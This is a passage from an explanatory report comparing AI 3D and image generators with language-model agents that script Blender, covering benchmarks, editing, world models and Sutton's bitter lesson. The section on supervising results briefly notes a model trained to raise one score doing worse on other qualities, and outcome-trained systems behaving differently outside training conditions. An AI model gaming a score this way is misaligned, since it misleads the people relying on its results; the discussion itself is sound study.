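The network receives the mixture *x*ₜ, *t* and the picture, and learns to predict *ε* − *x*₀, the direction from the data to the noise. Suppose one number in the data is 2 and the matching noise is −1. At *t* = 0.75, the mixture is 0.25 × 2 + 0.75 × (−1) = −0.25, and the correct prediction is −1 − 2 = −3. Subtracting 0.75 times the prediction from the mixture gives −0.25 − 0.75 × (−3) = 2, the original number.

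When the network generates a new object, it has no original to recover, and many objects could fit the same picture. Its first prediction is roughly an average of them, so it moves only a short way from the noise toward that prediction, then predicts again and repeats. A decoder turns the result back into voxels, and a fixed procedure joins their points into a mesh. On an Nvidia H100, a data-centre processor, the process takes about 3 seconds for a grid with 512 voxels on each side, 17 seconds for 1,024 and a minute for 1,536.

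Voxel size limits the detail. If a desk lamp 0.6 m tall fills the height of a grid 1,024 voxels high, each voxel is about 0.6 mm wide. The two sides of a paper shade 0.3 mm thick would often pass through the same voxel, so the system would tend to place a single point between them and blend their colours. Xiang and colleagues also report that some objects have small holes, most of which ordinary mesh software can fill. The voxels contain no information about parts, so the mesh doesn't mark where the shade ends and the stem begins.

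*Filigree3D* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) extends this design to 2,048 voxels on each side, which would halve the voxel size for the lamp. The system generates only the shape, in about a minute. The input picture shows one side of the object, so the network has to infer the back from shapes it has learned.

### Where generators have an advantage

To make a convincing portrait in Blender, somebody has to model the face and hair, set how light scatters in the skin, and place the lamps. An image generator has learned from photographs how all of these look together. Even Willison concedes that image models are better at photorealism.

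Irregular shapes pose a similar problem for code. Xiang and colleagues' examples include a garden trellis covered in ivy and a dwarf blacksmith. A script can generate ivy from rules, but the language model writing it has to find rules that suit that plant and that trellis, and a blacksmith needs entirely different ones. TRELLIS.2 makes both by the same process.

Generators are also fast. LL3M's agents took about ten minutes to make and refine an object. In that time, TRELLIS.2 could make about 35 objects at its middle resolution. This comparison is rough because the two systems ran on different hardware and made different things. Still, a user who can generate many versions of a lamp and choose one has less need to correct any of them.

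Another argument is that a generator isn't limited to the operations a tool's designers foresaw. A model that works through CLI-Anything, for example, can use only the few Blender modifiers that the system supports. A generator's designers do still choose the format of its output, which limits what it can produce. TRELLIS.2 describes a material with six numbers, none of which represents emitted light, so an artist who wants the bulb of a generated lamp to glow has to add that afterwards.

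Supporters also value being able to train the whole system on the result that matters, whereas training a language model to operate Blender leaves Blender unchanged. Every part of a generator is a network, so training could in principle adjust them all together, though developers often train them separately. Zhao and colleagues trained the autoencoder by itself and left Qwen3-VL unchanged. They used scores on finished pictures to adjust the main network and, in a separate round, the prompt enhancer. TRELLIS.2 also runs its three networks in sequence, so if the first leaves out a lamp's thin stem, the second has no voxels in which to build it.

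### How people edit a generated picture

Most users edit by typing another instruction. Qwen-Image-2.0 feeds the request and a compressed version of the old picture into its main network, which generates a new picture. OpenAI offers the same kind of editing. According to its *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026), people create more than 3 billion images a week with its image models, and the new version follows instructions more reliably over several turns. Android Authority reports that the new version can change a background without altering the subject, or correct the text in a picture and keep the rest.

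Because the network generates the whole picture again, an edit can also change things the user didn't ask to change. Zhao and colleagues asked several models to put a hat on a cat and place a carrot and a tissue in front of it. An earlier Qwen model changed the cat's fur, and a competing model changed its posture. The new Qwen model preserved both, though its developers chose the example. Training that rewards consistency makes unwanted changes less likely but doesn't rule them out. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* likewise describes edits that retain "more of the details" rather than all of them.

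A mask gives a firmer guarantee. The user paints over the area to change, and the system generates new content there and copies everything else from the old picture. For each pixel,

result = *m* × new + (1 − *m*) × old,

where *m* is 1 inside the mask and 0 outside it. Pixels outside the mask stay exactly as they were, which is sometimes a drawback. If a user masks a lit desk lamp and removes it, the pool of light on the table remains.

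Some companies are trying to make generators return separate pieces. Ideogram (2026), which specialises in pictures for graphic design, released Ideogram 4.0 in June. One of its tools cuts the subject out of a finished picture, and another, Layerize, turns lettering and graphics into editable layers. Because both work on a finished picture, software has to fill in the area behind a headline. Ideogram promised that a later release would produce editable text and movable layers directly. In November it was promoting version 4.5, and its home page emphasised readable lettering and edits that follow the user's intent.

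Ideogram 4.0 also accepts a layout as structured text. Ideogram's product page shows a poster for the animated film *Flow*, with a description and a bounding box for every item. Each box is four numbers that mark the item's top, left, bottom and right edges. The title's box is [503, 102, 608, 497]. To move the title up, a designer can lower the first and third numbers and generate the poster again. According to Ideogram's model card, the company trained the model entirely on descriptions in this format, which name everything in a picture, so that it would learn more from each example. Users who don't want to write the format can have a language model do it.

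A designer can read and change this description before the picture exists, as with a Blender script, but the generator has more freedom in how it carries the description out. Giving the title a new box may also change the cat slightly. A description can contradict itself without causing an error. In one of Ideogram's own examples, the same living-room wall is orange in one line and mustard yellow in another. In a typical Blender scene, the wall would have one material with one base colour, which a reader could look up.

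### Which approach the bitter lesson favours

*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) is probably the best-known argument for learning over human design. Sutton reviewed 70 years of AI research and concluded that general methods that can use more computing power eventually win by a large margin. Computing keeps getting cheaper, so these methods keep improving. Researchers who build in their own knowledge of a subject make progress at first but then level off. In 1997, a program that relied on massive search beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, to the dismay of most computer chess researchers, who had tried to use human understanding of the game. Sutton found the same pattern in Go and speech recognition.

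Another of Sutton's examples applies to the lamp made of three cylinders. Early researchers in computer vision tried to describe images in terms of edges or "generalized cylinders", and the field later discarded both ideas. Sutton also warned against building simple ways of thinking about space, objects or symmetries into AI systems. Blender contains many of these, including ready-made cylinders and a modifier that mirrors a shape. On this reading, a network that learns shapes from examples should eventually do better than a model that relies on Blender's tools.

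However, today's generators also contain a lot of human design. Xiang and colleagues chose the voxels, the order of the three networks and the six material numbers. Ideogram comes close to rejecting the lesson, arguing that good typography and precise layout "do not come for free" from general models that handle both text and images, and require a model engineered for the purpose.

Willison reads Sutton's lesson as favouring general language models, and there is a good case for his reading. Sutton warned against building human knowledge into an AI system, but Blender remains outside the model that operates it. A more capable model can do without Blender's ready-made cylinders and write code that places every point of a mesh. Trying a script, looking at the render and revising the script is also a form of search, and Sutton names search and learning as the two methods that benefit most from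 more computing power.

Another difficulty for 3D generators is that more computing power does not supply more good training examples. A Go program can create its own training data by playing against itself, because the rules determine who won, but no rule determines whether a lamp looks good. Li and colleagues had to select objects whose fine details became clearer at higher resolution, because a large collection did not guarantee such detail.

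Sutton's argument is more useful for judging designs within each approach than for choosing between them. It counts against both LL3M's fixed division into six roles and TRELLIS.2's fixed order of three networks. If either approach is closer to the general methods he recommends, it is the one that uses a general language model. Image generators increasingly depend on such models too. Qwen-Image-2.0 and Ideogram 4.0 both interpret requests with a version of Qwen3-VL, a general model for language and images. But Sutton was writing about performance, so his argument does not settle whether people will be able to edit the result.

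### World models and game engines

Some investors expect learned systems to replace even the software that draws interactive 3D worlds. A game engine, such as Unreal Engine or Unity, stores the objects in a world, applies rules to them and computes each picture from the result. A world model is a network that generates the pictures itself, based on what has already happened and what the user does. Google DeepMind revealed its world model Genie 3 in August 2025. NeurIPS's *Genie 3*, the summary of a conference talk, describes worlds that stay consistent for minutes and that users can explore at 24 pictures a second, or one about every 42 milliseconds. Users can also type requests to change the world while exploring it.

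*Inside Google DeepMind's Quest to Build Infinite Digital Worlds*, an article in an investor's newsletter, says leading start-ups have taught models to simulate reality more richly than game engines can. After a release of Genie 3, Unity's shares fell by more than 24%. *Pixels vs. Purpose*, a company blog post that criticises the panic, attributes it to the idea that studios may no longer need teams of a thousand people working for a decade if one prompt can produce a detailed interactive world.

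Tim Sweeney, Epic's chief executive, predicted "constant leapfrogging" between AI built around engines and AI built around world models until the two merge, according to Naavik's *Project Genie and the Stock Market's Category Error*. In June 2026 Epic presented plans for Unreal Engine 6 that include AI features to speed up development, according to PC Gamer's *Tim Sweeney on the future of games* (2026). Unity expects world models to complement engines. Both companies sell engines, so they have an interest in engines and world models being used together.

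They also have a technical argument. Naavik points out that engines provide a stable record of the world and deterministic simulation, in which the same actions always have the same effects. If a player opens a door, the engine records that it is open, and it stays open until something closes it. A world model producing 24 pictures a second has to keep the door open through 86,400 pictures every hour without such a record. A few minutes of consistency may be enough for a short interactive scene, but a game that people play for months, with saved progress and other players, needs much more. Even a world model with a far better memory would not automatically let designers change the price of a sword or the strength of gravity.

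### Supervising results instead of steps

Another argument for training on results came up in the discussion of Ought's proposal that people should supervise each step. One reader doubted that systems made of understandable parts remain easy to understand as they grow. If people know what result a network was trained to achieve, and in what conditions, they may predict its failures better than those of equally capable hand-written code that runs to thousands of lines. Both can fail badly on inputs chosen to trip them up, but the reader thought developers could probably automate the search for such inputs more easily with the network. People have limited time for supervision and might do better to spend it defining good results than designing complex procedures.

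The Qwen team's system collects its model's failures from tests and users and sorts them by likely cause. If the training data has too few pictures of some kind, the system assembles more. If the model can make the picture but misinterprets the request, the system changes the prompt enhancer. For other failures, it changes the rewards used in training. Zhao and colleagues write that people intervene only to review and filter new data, so nobody has to find the step where a particular picture went wrong.

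LL3M's piano keyboard gives the objection some support. Its script was easy to read, but the finished keyboard was still missing black keys. Counting the keys in the picture would have revealed the mistake without reading any code, and the same check would work on a keyboard from a generator.

But somebody has to think of counting the keys, because a score for beauty would probably miss the mistake. A model trained to raise that score may also do worse on other qualities, and Zhao and colleagues had to keep adjusting the balance between their scores during training to prevent this. Another participant in the discussion warned that a system trained only on results may behave differently in conditions its training did not cover.

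The objection is most persuasive where people can judge a result quickly and easily, such as a picture of a lamp. It is less persuasive for a bridge, because the bridge has to stand for decades and engineers need reasons to trust the design before anyone drives across it.

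## The case for using generators as tools inside the pipeline

A language model that operates expert software can also call a generator as a tool. The model writes scripts for the parts that are easy to describe as commands and sends the rest to the generator. It then imports, checks, edits and arranges everything in ordinary software. Supporters hope to get the things generators make well, such as ivy and blacksmiths, while keeping named objects and the ability to make local edits.

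*Vision-as-Inverse-Graphics Agent via Interleaved Multimodal Reasoning* (2026) presents VIGA, a Blender agent that is prompted to start by generating the complex objects it can't build from basic geometry. It then places them in the scene and uses simple shapes to build whatever is missing.

### The generators BlenderMCP can call

The community project BlenderMCP, developed by ahujasid, gives ordinary Blender users the same choice. Its documentation, *BlenderMCP*, lists nine tools. One of them, `generate_3d`, sends a description or a reference picture to Tripo, Meshy, Hyper3D Rodin or Tencent's Hunyuan3D, and imports the result into the open scene. The user needs either an account with the service or the project's Premium plan.

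Two other tools help the model check what arrived. One lists the objects in the scene with details such as position and materials, and the other returns pictures from several angles, including wireframe and X-ray views.

The model has little control over how a service makes an object. In an earlier version of the Hyper3D tool, it could specify the shape only through pictures and a ratio of length to width to height. The object came back at a standard size and usually needed rescaling. Meshy now returns objects at a plausible real-world height, standing on the ground.

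The language model can also search libraries of existing 3D models, such as Poly Pizza, which has roughly 10,600 free ones. For a common object like a chair, this may be easier than writing a script or calling a generator.

### A statue on a plinth

Suppose a user wants a carved stone figure 1.20 m tall on a plain plinth 0.60 m square and 0.90 m high. The plinth is a box, which takes a line or two of Python. The face and the folds of the robe are much harder to write as commands, so the driving model sends a picture of the figure to a 3D generator. The picture should leave out the plinth, because otherwise the generator will probably produce one too, joined to the figure's feet in the same mesh.

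Say the mesh arrives upright, centred on the origin and 1.9 units tall. Blender treats a unit as a metre by default, so the model scales the figure by 1.20 / 1.9, or about 0.63, to make it 1.20 m tall. The top of the plinth is at 0.90 m and half the scaled figure's height is 0.60 m, so the figure's centre belongs at 1.50 m.

The lowest point of the figure now touches the plinth, but if that point is a single toe, the rest of the base hangs slightly above the stone. This is a silent fault, like the lamp's floating shade. The model can remove the gap by cutting the bottom of the mesh flat.

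| Part | Made by | What a person can adjust directly | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plinth | Script | Width, depth, height, edges and material | Nothing important |
| Statue's shape | Generator | Overall size, position and angle; individual points of the mesh | Named parts, such as an arm, and their dimensions |
| Statue's surface | Generator | The colour picture wrapped around the mesh | Usually, separate materials for skin and cloth |
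| Lights and camera | Script | Every setting | Nothing important |

To make the plinth 10 cm taller, the user changes its height and moves the statue up by the same amount. Raising the statue's arm takes more work because the mesh doesn't mark where the arm begins. An artist has to select the arm by hand, then bend it or add a skeleton to control it. The user could instead generate a new statue with its arm raised. The new statue might have a different face, but the plinth, lights and camera would stay the same.

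### Choosing which parts to generate

*HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026) describes a system from the robotics company Holiday Robotics that builds simulated factories for testing robots. The system uses a fixed rule to choose between a mesh generator and Blender. A language model first turns each request into a list of requirements. If these concern only varied shapes or appearance, the system calls the mesh generator. If they include dimensions, counts, wall thicknesses, clearances or moving parts, a model writes a Blender program instead. The kind of object makes no difference, so the same container can be made with either tool, depending on the requirements.

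The company tested the rule on factory objects such as storage boxes and racks. When a vision model judged visual shape, the mesh generator passed 80% of the judgments and code passed none. When a rack or peg needed a diameter accurate to 3 mm, code succeeded every time and the mesh generator never did. The generator produced the requested number of pockets in 37.5% of checks, and code did so in all of them.

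Taken literally, this rule would have the whole statue built in code because the user specified its height. Splitting the request into two objects avoids the problem, since the model can generate the figure at any size and scale it afterwards. Scaling would not meet a finer requirement, such as a hand that must grip a real 12 mm rod.

Fewer objects may also need a generator as the language models that operate the software improve. *Procedura* (2026) presents an agent that builds detailed objects with many parts entirely in code, using a general language model with no 3D training. It outperformed 3D generators on two sets of tests. In a few years, a longer script may be enough to make a statue.

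### How MeshAxiom makes and stores a part

Even a good generated mesh can be awkward to work with. In tests reported in *MeshAxiom* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), TRELLIS.2 produced an average of 6.5 million triangles per object. The Alaya Lab team released MeshAxiom in November 2026 to give driving models smaller meshes and tools for checking and reusing them.

The driving model first calls the mesh generator, MeshAxiom-Base, with one picture and a face budget, which is the target number of triangles. One network places the corners of the triangles. It starts with large cubes of space and repeatedly divides the occupied ones into eight, until it has positions on a grid 512 cells wide. A second network determines which corners to join. Yu and colleagues trained both on 600,000 objects made for Unreal Engine, each with fewer than 20,000 triangles. The run saves the picture and records the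 face budget and random seed in `request.json`.

Geometry tools then count the mesh's separate pieces and its open edges, which can indicate holes. The driving model reads these counts and looks at rendered views. It can request small repairs and discard any that fail a quality check. When the tools fill holes for display, they work on a copy and leave the original mesh unchanged.

Material tools add the colours. Another generator, Pixal3D, makes a first version. The tools project the reference picture onto the surfaces it shows and repaint the object from several angles, guided by renders of the bare mesh.

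The driving model next checks the object's geometry, its appearance and whether it exports properly. If any check fails, the model revises its work and tries again. If the object passes, the model adds it to a library, where an asset record links the mesh to its renders and reference picture. A separate catalogue lists alternative materials for the same mesh. The system also stores a trace of the run's tool calls, scores, token counts and times.

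Other programs can then place the object in a scene by giving its name and position. In one animation, 134 copies of a single panel form a shell around a star. The panel has 3,115 triangles, so the shell has about 417,000, far fewer than an average TRELLIS.2 mesh. Because the scene refers to the panel by name, someone could change the entire shell by replacing the panel in the library. Yu and colleagues built 123 objects this way and reused them in 19 assemblies and 12 animated scenes.

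Small meshes suit spaceship panels better than carved stone. If the statue has about a square metre of surface, 4,000 triangles would average a little over 2 cm on each side. Even 20,000, the limit in the training data, would average about 1 cm. The user would have to paint on any finer chisel marks. Putting them in the shape itself requires a generator that produces denser meshes, which are slower to edit.

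### What the MeshAxiom experiments measured

Yu and colleagues tested the generator on 500 objects that were not in its training data. They measured how far each generated surface *A* was from the original surface *B* with the Chamfer distance:

CD = (average distance from *A* to the nearest point of *B*) + (average distance from *B* to the nearest point of *A*).

Each original was scaled so that its longest side was 2 units. With a budget of 4,000 triangles, MeshAxiom-Base scored 0.125, which means the surfaces were on average about 3% of the object's length apart. The best competitor, the original TRELLIS, scored 0.301, or about 7.5%.

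The test favoured MeshAxiom in one respect, because the 500 objects came from the same kind of source as its training data. The team also didn't adjust each result's size or angle to fit the original, so a generator that produced the right shape at a slightly wrong scale would score lower. Pixal3D did slightly better on one measure that compares the mesh with the input picture.

The meshes had close to the requested number of triangles, averaging 1,978 for a face budget of 2,000, 4,188 for 4,000 and 8,837 for 8,000. With the 4,000 budget, generation took a median of 6.7 seconds on an Nvidia H200 processor.

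The team then gave a driving model three jobs, once with a small MeshAxiom mesh and once with a dense one from TRELLIS.2.

| Job | Time with small mesh | Time with dense mesh | Saving in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export within size limits | 86.5 s | 357.8 s | 9% |
| Add a skeleton and make the object fly | 499.8 s | 535.9 s | 2% |
| Assemble rigid parts | 91.9 s | 106.8 s | 32% |

These results are preliminary because the team tested each mesh only twice per job. Export took much longer for the dense mesh because it first needed simplifying or rebuilding to meet the limits, while the small mesh could be exported directly. Yu and colleagues did not repeat the jobs with an already simplified TRELLIS.2 mesh, which would have been a fairer comparison.

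To improve the process, they also had a language model read the stored traces from work on 24 objects and write a new workflow, which they tested on 24 others. For each successful object, average token use fell from 77,690 to 20,736 and average time from 158.8 seconds to 104.2. Running the old workflow again reduced these averages only to 69,006 tokens and 151.6 seconds. The figures exclude the tokens and time spent learning the new workflow. Much of the saving may come from not having to decide how to process each object individually.

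### NeoWorld-Pro, which writes every object as code

*NeoWorld-Pro* (He, Soong and colleagues, August 2026) takes a different approach to a similar job. It turns one photograph into a scene that a robot can practise in. A model lists the objects, estimates their positions and works out which ones rest on others. For each foreground object, it then writes one Blender program for the shape and another for any moving joints. It compares renders with the photograph and revises the code.

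He et al. considered generating meshes directly but preferred code, partly because a language model can use general knowledge to fill in what the photograph hides. If a drawer handle is visible, the model can write code for a whole drawer with space inside. Later stages can also reuse and edit the code.

The system tests each object in a physics simulator. One easel's braces swung by 37 degrees under gravity, and the model reduced this to 0.16 degrees by increasing the friction and damping in the joints. To arrange the whole scene, the system tries 16 slightly different layouts at a time and uses the best four to choose the next 16. It scores each layout on how well it matches the photograph, whether objects overlap and whether anything drifts or falls.

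In 30 test scenes, none of NeoWorld-Pro's objects overlapped and every scene was stable. Objects overlapped in 57% of VIGA's scenes, and only 23% of its scenes were stable. NeoWorld-Pro had used a simulator to correct the same kinds of fault that the test counted, so these results don't show that code is better than generated meshes. When He and colleagues removed the simulator, success on robot tasks fell from about 93% to 44%, though the objects were still code.

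A system could give generated objects the same stability test, checking whether the statue stands on its plinth or falls over. A generated cabinet would be more likely to fail the test of moving parts, because its drawers would usually be part of one continuous surface. NeoWorld-Pro handles only rigid and jointed objects, so it can't make cloth or water, and the team tested it on scenes with fewer than ten objects.

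### What the combination gives up

Nobody can read how a generator made a particular part, but a person can inspect what went in and what came out. Suppose the statue has six fingers. `request.json` gives the face budget and seed, but no line of code specifies the sixth finger. The user can still check the reference picture. If it also has six fingers, the user should correct it before calling the generator again. If it has five, the mesh generator made the mistake, and the user can try another seed or remove the extra finger by hand.

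Generated parts allow fewer kinds of repair than scripted ones. When a scripted part fails a check, Holiday Robotics' system edits the program. When a generated part fails, the system can fix some local defects, such as walls that are too thin, but for most others it has to generate the object again. If the mesh lacks a requested feature, such as handles, the system changes the object's label to match the mesh. Relabeling is reasonable for filling a factory with varied props, but it doesn't help a user who needs handles.

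A generated part can be a separate object, which limits the damage from a bad one. In *WorldSmith* (Gui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a driving model builds a rough placeholder for every object before it calls TRELLIS.2 to generate a mesh. The system scales, turns and moves each mesh to fit its placeholder, and a reviewer keeps whichever of the two is better. A failed mesh therefore leaves one crude object in an otherwise finished scene. In tests, this method placed objects somewhat more accurately than having the same model write the whole scene as code.

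Gui and colleagues' system also protects existing work during edits. The driving model must list the objects it may change, and the system marks the result incomplete if any point on another object differs from the original. This check only compares points before and after the edit, so the statue's mesh doesn't need named parts.

The choice of generator determines whether someone can make the same part again. MeshAxiom's model weights are public, so anyone who has saved the picture, budget and seed can repeat the call. ahujasid notes that Meshy always uses its latest model under BlenderMCP's Premium plan. The same request may produce a different statue next year, so a user who likes the current one should keep the mesh.

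## Which approach produces better work

A tool-driven pipeline has to produce good work as well as editable work. Named parts and adjustable dimensions are of little use if a statue doesn't look convincing. Few tests compare such pipelines directly with single generators, because researchers mostly compare generators with other generators and code-built objects with other code-built objects. In *Generative 3D Gaussians with Learned Density Control* (2026), for example, 32 people made 399 choices among the results of five generators. In *Hunyuan3D-Buffalo 1.0* (2026), people preferred the new generator's objects overall 56.6% of the time, against 14.4% for the original TRELLIS. Neither test included an object that a language model had built in code.

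### Code against trained 3D generators

*Agentic 3D Creation via Joint Agent-Program Design* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compares both approaches on the same tests. In its system, language-model agents plan an object, write a program for it, look at renders and revise the program. The agents write in a small modelling language that the team designed, rather than in Blender's Python. The language has commands for relations such as "place A on top of B", which would have kept the model from miscalculating the height of the desk lamp's shade.

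The team took 100 objects from three public collections and described each in two ways, which made 200 requests. They then used two automatic scores to compare the results with the requests. CLIP measures how well a picture matches a text, and VQA uses a model's answers to questions about the picture. Higher scores are better on both.

| Collection | Score | Wang and colleagues' system | BlenderMCP | TRELLIS |
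|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShapeNet | CLIP | 29.6 | Not tested | 28.3 |
| ShapeNet | VQA | 65.3 | Not tested | 68.3 |
| ABO | CLIP | 30.4 | 29.0 | 29.5 |
| ABO | VQA | 68.1 | 64.8 | 66.9 |
| Objaverse | CLIP | 29.1 | 28.4 | 27.7 |
| Objaverse | VQA | 69.4 | 66.2 | 68.1 |

The new system beat TRELLIS on five of the six scores, but TRELLIS beat BlenderMCP on three of four. The differences are small, and the scores depend more on how well an object matches its description than on how good it looks.

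TRELLIS did better at reproducing a set of 30 toys from pictures. Its FID, which compares the overall statistics of two sets of images, was 108, versus 185 for the new system and 215 for BlenderMCP (lower is better). Researchers usually calculate FID from thousands of images, so these values are rough, but they fit what Wang and colleagues saw. The generators made smoother surfaces with richer colours, but they did poorly on structured details such as bicycle spokes, and TRELLIS missed the four curved shelves that one request specified.

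The tests used the original TRELLIS rather than its successor, TRELLIS.2, so they may understate what generators can now do. They also didn't measure which of the two approaches people prefer. In a separate test, 38 people preferred the new system's objects to those of Scene Language on visual quality in 87% of comparisons, but Scene Language also builds objects from code, so this result doesn't compare the two approaches.

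When the team replaced its modelling language with ordinary Blender scripts, the VQA score on ShapeNet fell from 65.3 to 63.0, and the agents needed an average of 6.1 rounds of revision instead of 4.3. The language's commands, such as one that puts a shade on top of a stem, are easier for a person to follow than a list of coordinates, and they apparently helped the model too.

### Objects with working joints

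People compared code with trained generators in a test of objects with moving parts. *Articraft* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a language model writes a Python program for an object such as a cabinet or a folding drone, including its hinges and sliding joints. The system uses a purpose-built toolkit instead of Blender and doesn't show the model any renders. The toolkit checks for floating or overlapping parts, and the model can add its own checks, such as whether a drawer stays in its rails.

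The team wrote 230 requests, five for each of 46 categories, and ran six systems on them. They tested Articraft with GPT-5.4 and with GPT-5.5, the trained generators PhysX-Anything and URDF-Anything+, and Articulate-Anything, whose agents assemble parts from a library. The sixth system was OpenAI's coding agent Codex, using GPT-5.5 without the toolkit. For about 40 objects each, 125 students with no special expertise ranked the best three of the six versions.

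Articraft beat all the other systems. Codex came second to last, behind at least one of the trained generators, so a capable model that writes code isn't enough by itself to beat a generator. Since Codex and one version of Articraft used the same language model, much of the difference between them must come from the toolkit and its checks.

The test may have put the generators at a disadvantage. Their input was a picture that an image model had made from each written request, but the students judged the results against the request itself. Any mistake in the picture would therefore count against the generator. The students ranked overall quality and match to the request, and did not score the joints separately.

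Zhou and colleagues checked joints more directly when they used Articraft to make 10,909 objects for a public dataset. They rated each object by hand for realism, expected movements and physical mistakes such as floating parts. They kept 92%, and each attempt cost about $1.14. They had first picked categories that Articraft handled well, so it would probably do worse on arbitrary requests.

The automatic checks missed some silent faults. One screw-cap bottle had a badly misshapen body, but the body was a single connected mesh and the cap turned correctly, so the program passed. A spray bottle's trigger could cut through the bottle as it moved. A rice cooker and a refrigerator looked plausible from outside but lacked proper interiors.

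### Rebuilding a given object

Other tests measure how closely a model's script reproduces a target. *BlenderGym* (Gu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) applies this test to editing. Each of its 245 tasks gives the model a Blender scene, the scene's script and pictures of a changed version, and the model must edit the script to match the pictures. The changes affect shapes, materials, lighting, the positions of objects, or sliders that control features such as a facial expression.

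Ten ordinary Blender users tried about a fifth of the tasks, with up to eight minutes for each, roughly the average time a model took. They did far better than the 13 models. When the task was to move an object, the best model's Chamfer distance from the target was more than five times theirs. The models included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are long out of date, so the size of the gap is mainly of historical interest.

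Liu, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *3DHarnessBench*, tested much newer models in September 2026. They took 100 objects, each from a different category, from *3DCodeBench* (Gao, Shu and colleagues, 2026), an earlier test of modelling in Blender. The objects included a bird, a crustacean and a staircase. Seven models had to write Blender code to rebuild each object, with four levels of access to the target:

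- **One view:** a single picture.
- **Four views:** pictures from four sides.
- **Camera control:** the model could look at the target from any angle and zoom in.
- **Full access:** the model could also measure the target in Blender, but its instructions forbade copying it.

With one or four views, the models had three rounds to compare their work with the pictures and revise it. With camera control or full access, they could continue until they judged the work finished.

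One of Liu and colleagues' two main measures of shape was the Chamfer distance, on which a perfect copy would score about 0. The MeshAxiom team also used it, but the two sets of scores aren't comparable because Liu and colleagues scaled both objects to fit a sphere of radius 1, compared 8,192 points on each surface and squared the distances before averaging them.

The other measure came from Uni3D, a network that turns a shape into a list of numbers, with similar lists for similar shapes. If *a* is the list for the target and *b* the list for the copy, then

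similarity = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|).

The numerator multiplies the matching numbers in the two lists and adds the results, and the denominator removes the effect of the lists' overall size. A score of 1 means the network represents the two shapes the same way. The Chamfer distance measures whether the surfaces are in the right places, while Uni3D is closer to a measure of overall resemblance.

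The Uni3D scores were:

| Model | One view | Four views | Camera control | Full access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 0.725 | 0.748 | 0.871 | 0.927 |
| Fable 5 | 0.733 | 0.764 | 0.832 | 0.884 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.715 | 0.745 | 0.823 | 0.879 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 0.740 | 0.768 | 0.809 | 0.857 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.678 | 0.713 | 0.819 | 0.848 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.728 | 0.753 | 0.691 | 0.783 |
| MiniMax M3 | 0.495 | 0.577 | 0.482 | 0.679 |

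Opus 5 had the best score, 0.927, with full access. Its Chamfer distance was 0.002, which corresponds to a typical gap of roughly 3% to 4% of the sphere's radius.

Compared with four fixed views, camera control helped five models and hurt two. Gemini 3.1 Pro looked at the target about five times per object and tended to stop early. MiniMax M3 looked about 32 times, but many of its views were distant, badly framed or repetitive. In a follow-up with ten objects, Gemini's score rose from 0.678 to 0.761 when the model received pictures that Fable 5 had taken. MiniMax's score rose from 0.372 to 0.615 when the system tidied the display before each picture. Both models had therefore lost quality partly because they inspected the target poorly.

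The highest scores depended on having a finished 3D object to measure, which someone who wants a new lamp doesn't have. A user with one reference photograph is closer to the one-view setting, where the best score was 0.740. The study included no trained 3D generator, so it doesn't show whether one would have done better from the same picture.

### Checking and revising the code

A scripted object can be judged only if its script runs. *CodeGen-3D* (Ji, Aditya and colleagues, 2026) tested eight general language models, a specialist model called BlenderLLM and a self-correcting agent on 100 descriptions. The general models failed 21% to 92% of the time, while the specialist and the agent failed 3% to 4% of the time. GPT-4o, acting as judge, also preferred the results from the specialist and the agent, although CLIP scores were similar across the systems. The January 2026 test included no human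 votes.

*3DCodeVerse* (Gao, Zeng and colleagues, October 2026) presents a system that divides an object among several coding agents, measures gaps and collisions, and has a vision model judge the renders. For single objects, the agents wrote code for Three.js, a library that displays 3D graphics in web browsers, rather than for Blender. The team tested some language models on 60 requests and others on 30. People then compared pairs of results without knowing which system had made each one.

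The new system's objects won 69% to 89% of preference comparisons with those made by the same language model in its usual setup. They also won 90% of comparisons with objects from Claude Design, a commercial product, when both systems used Claude Opus 5.5. In tests of jointed objects, scenes and graphics effects, the new system won 78% to 88% of comparisons. This is good evidence that checking improves code-built objects, but the team didn't compare them with meshes from a trained 3D generator.

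With Gemini 3.8 Flash, the improvement raised the average cost of an object from about 4 cents to $3.31. Gao and colleagues found that fine-tuning can prevent many reported faults. Qwen3.5-9B, a small open-weight model, failed to produce a working script for any of 212 Blender tasks, mostly because it used commands that Blender 5 no longer accepts. After the team fine-tuned it on programs they had collected, 85% of its scripts ran.

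The same request can still produce very different files. In one case, one run produced a single mesh with 4,796 triangles, and another produced a ten-part object with 61,340. The automatic judge scored the single mesh 0.91 and the ten-part object 0.70, although separate parts would normally be easier to edit. Choosing the highest-scoring result may therefore mean losing some of the editability that people want from code.

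### What professionals need

A game studio may need a mesh that bends cleanly at a character's elbow and has few enough triangles to run on a phone. A robotics team needs doors that open, and an engineer needs holes that fit real bolts. An object can look right in a picture and fail all of these requirements.

Liu and colleagues counted the separate pieces, loops and enclosed cavities in each mesh. Even for Opus 5 with full access, the median error was 47% of the target's total count, so a high Uni3D score doesn't guarantee the right structure. MeshAxiom reports how long its meshes took to export, but compares them only with another generator's meshes. None of these studies had professionals finish the same job from both a script and a generated mesh.

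A fair test would give a current pipeline and a current generator the same descriptions and reference pictures, and a similar budget. Opus 5 took about 33 minutes and $7.92 to rebuild an object with full access, and TRELLIS.2 could make more than 100 objects at its middle resolution in that time, so the generator should get many attempts. The test should also count the time a person spends choosing among those attempts.

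Professionals would then work on each result until it met a list of requirements set in advance. For a cabinet, these might include dimensions within 2 mm, separate doors, hinges that turn fully without collisions, a limit on triangles and successful export to a game engine. The study would mainly measure minutes of skilled work per accepted object, and also record the cost and the share of jobs that nobody could finish. The professionals would recognize the pipeline's files by their named parts and modifiers, but other people could judge the renders without seeing the files.

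### Which approach leads for different kinds of work

Single generators produce better photorealistic images, as Willison concedes, though the evidence is mostly informal. Gao and colleagues set the layout and camera path of their scenes in code, then pass the renders to video generators to make them look better. Skilled artists can make very realistic images in Blender, so the limit is mainly the language model's ability to build the scene.

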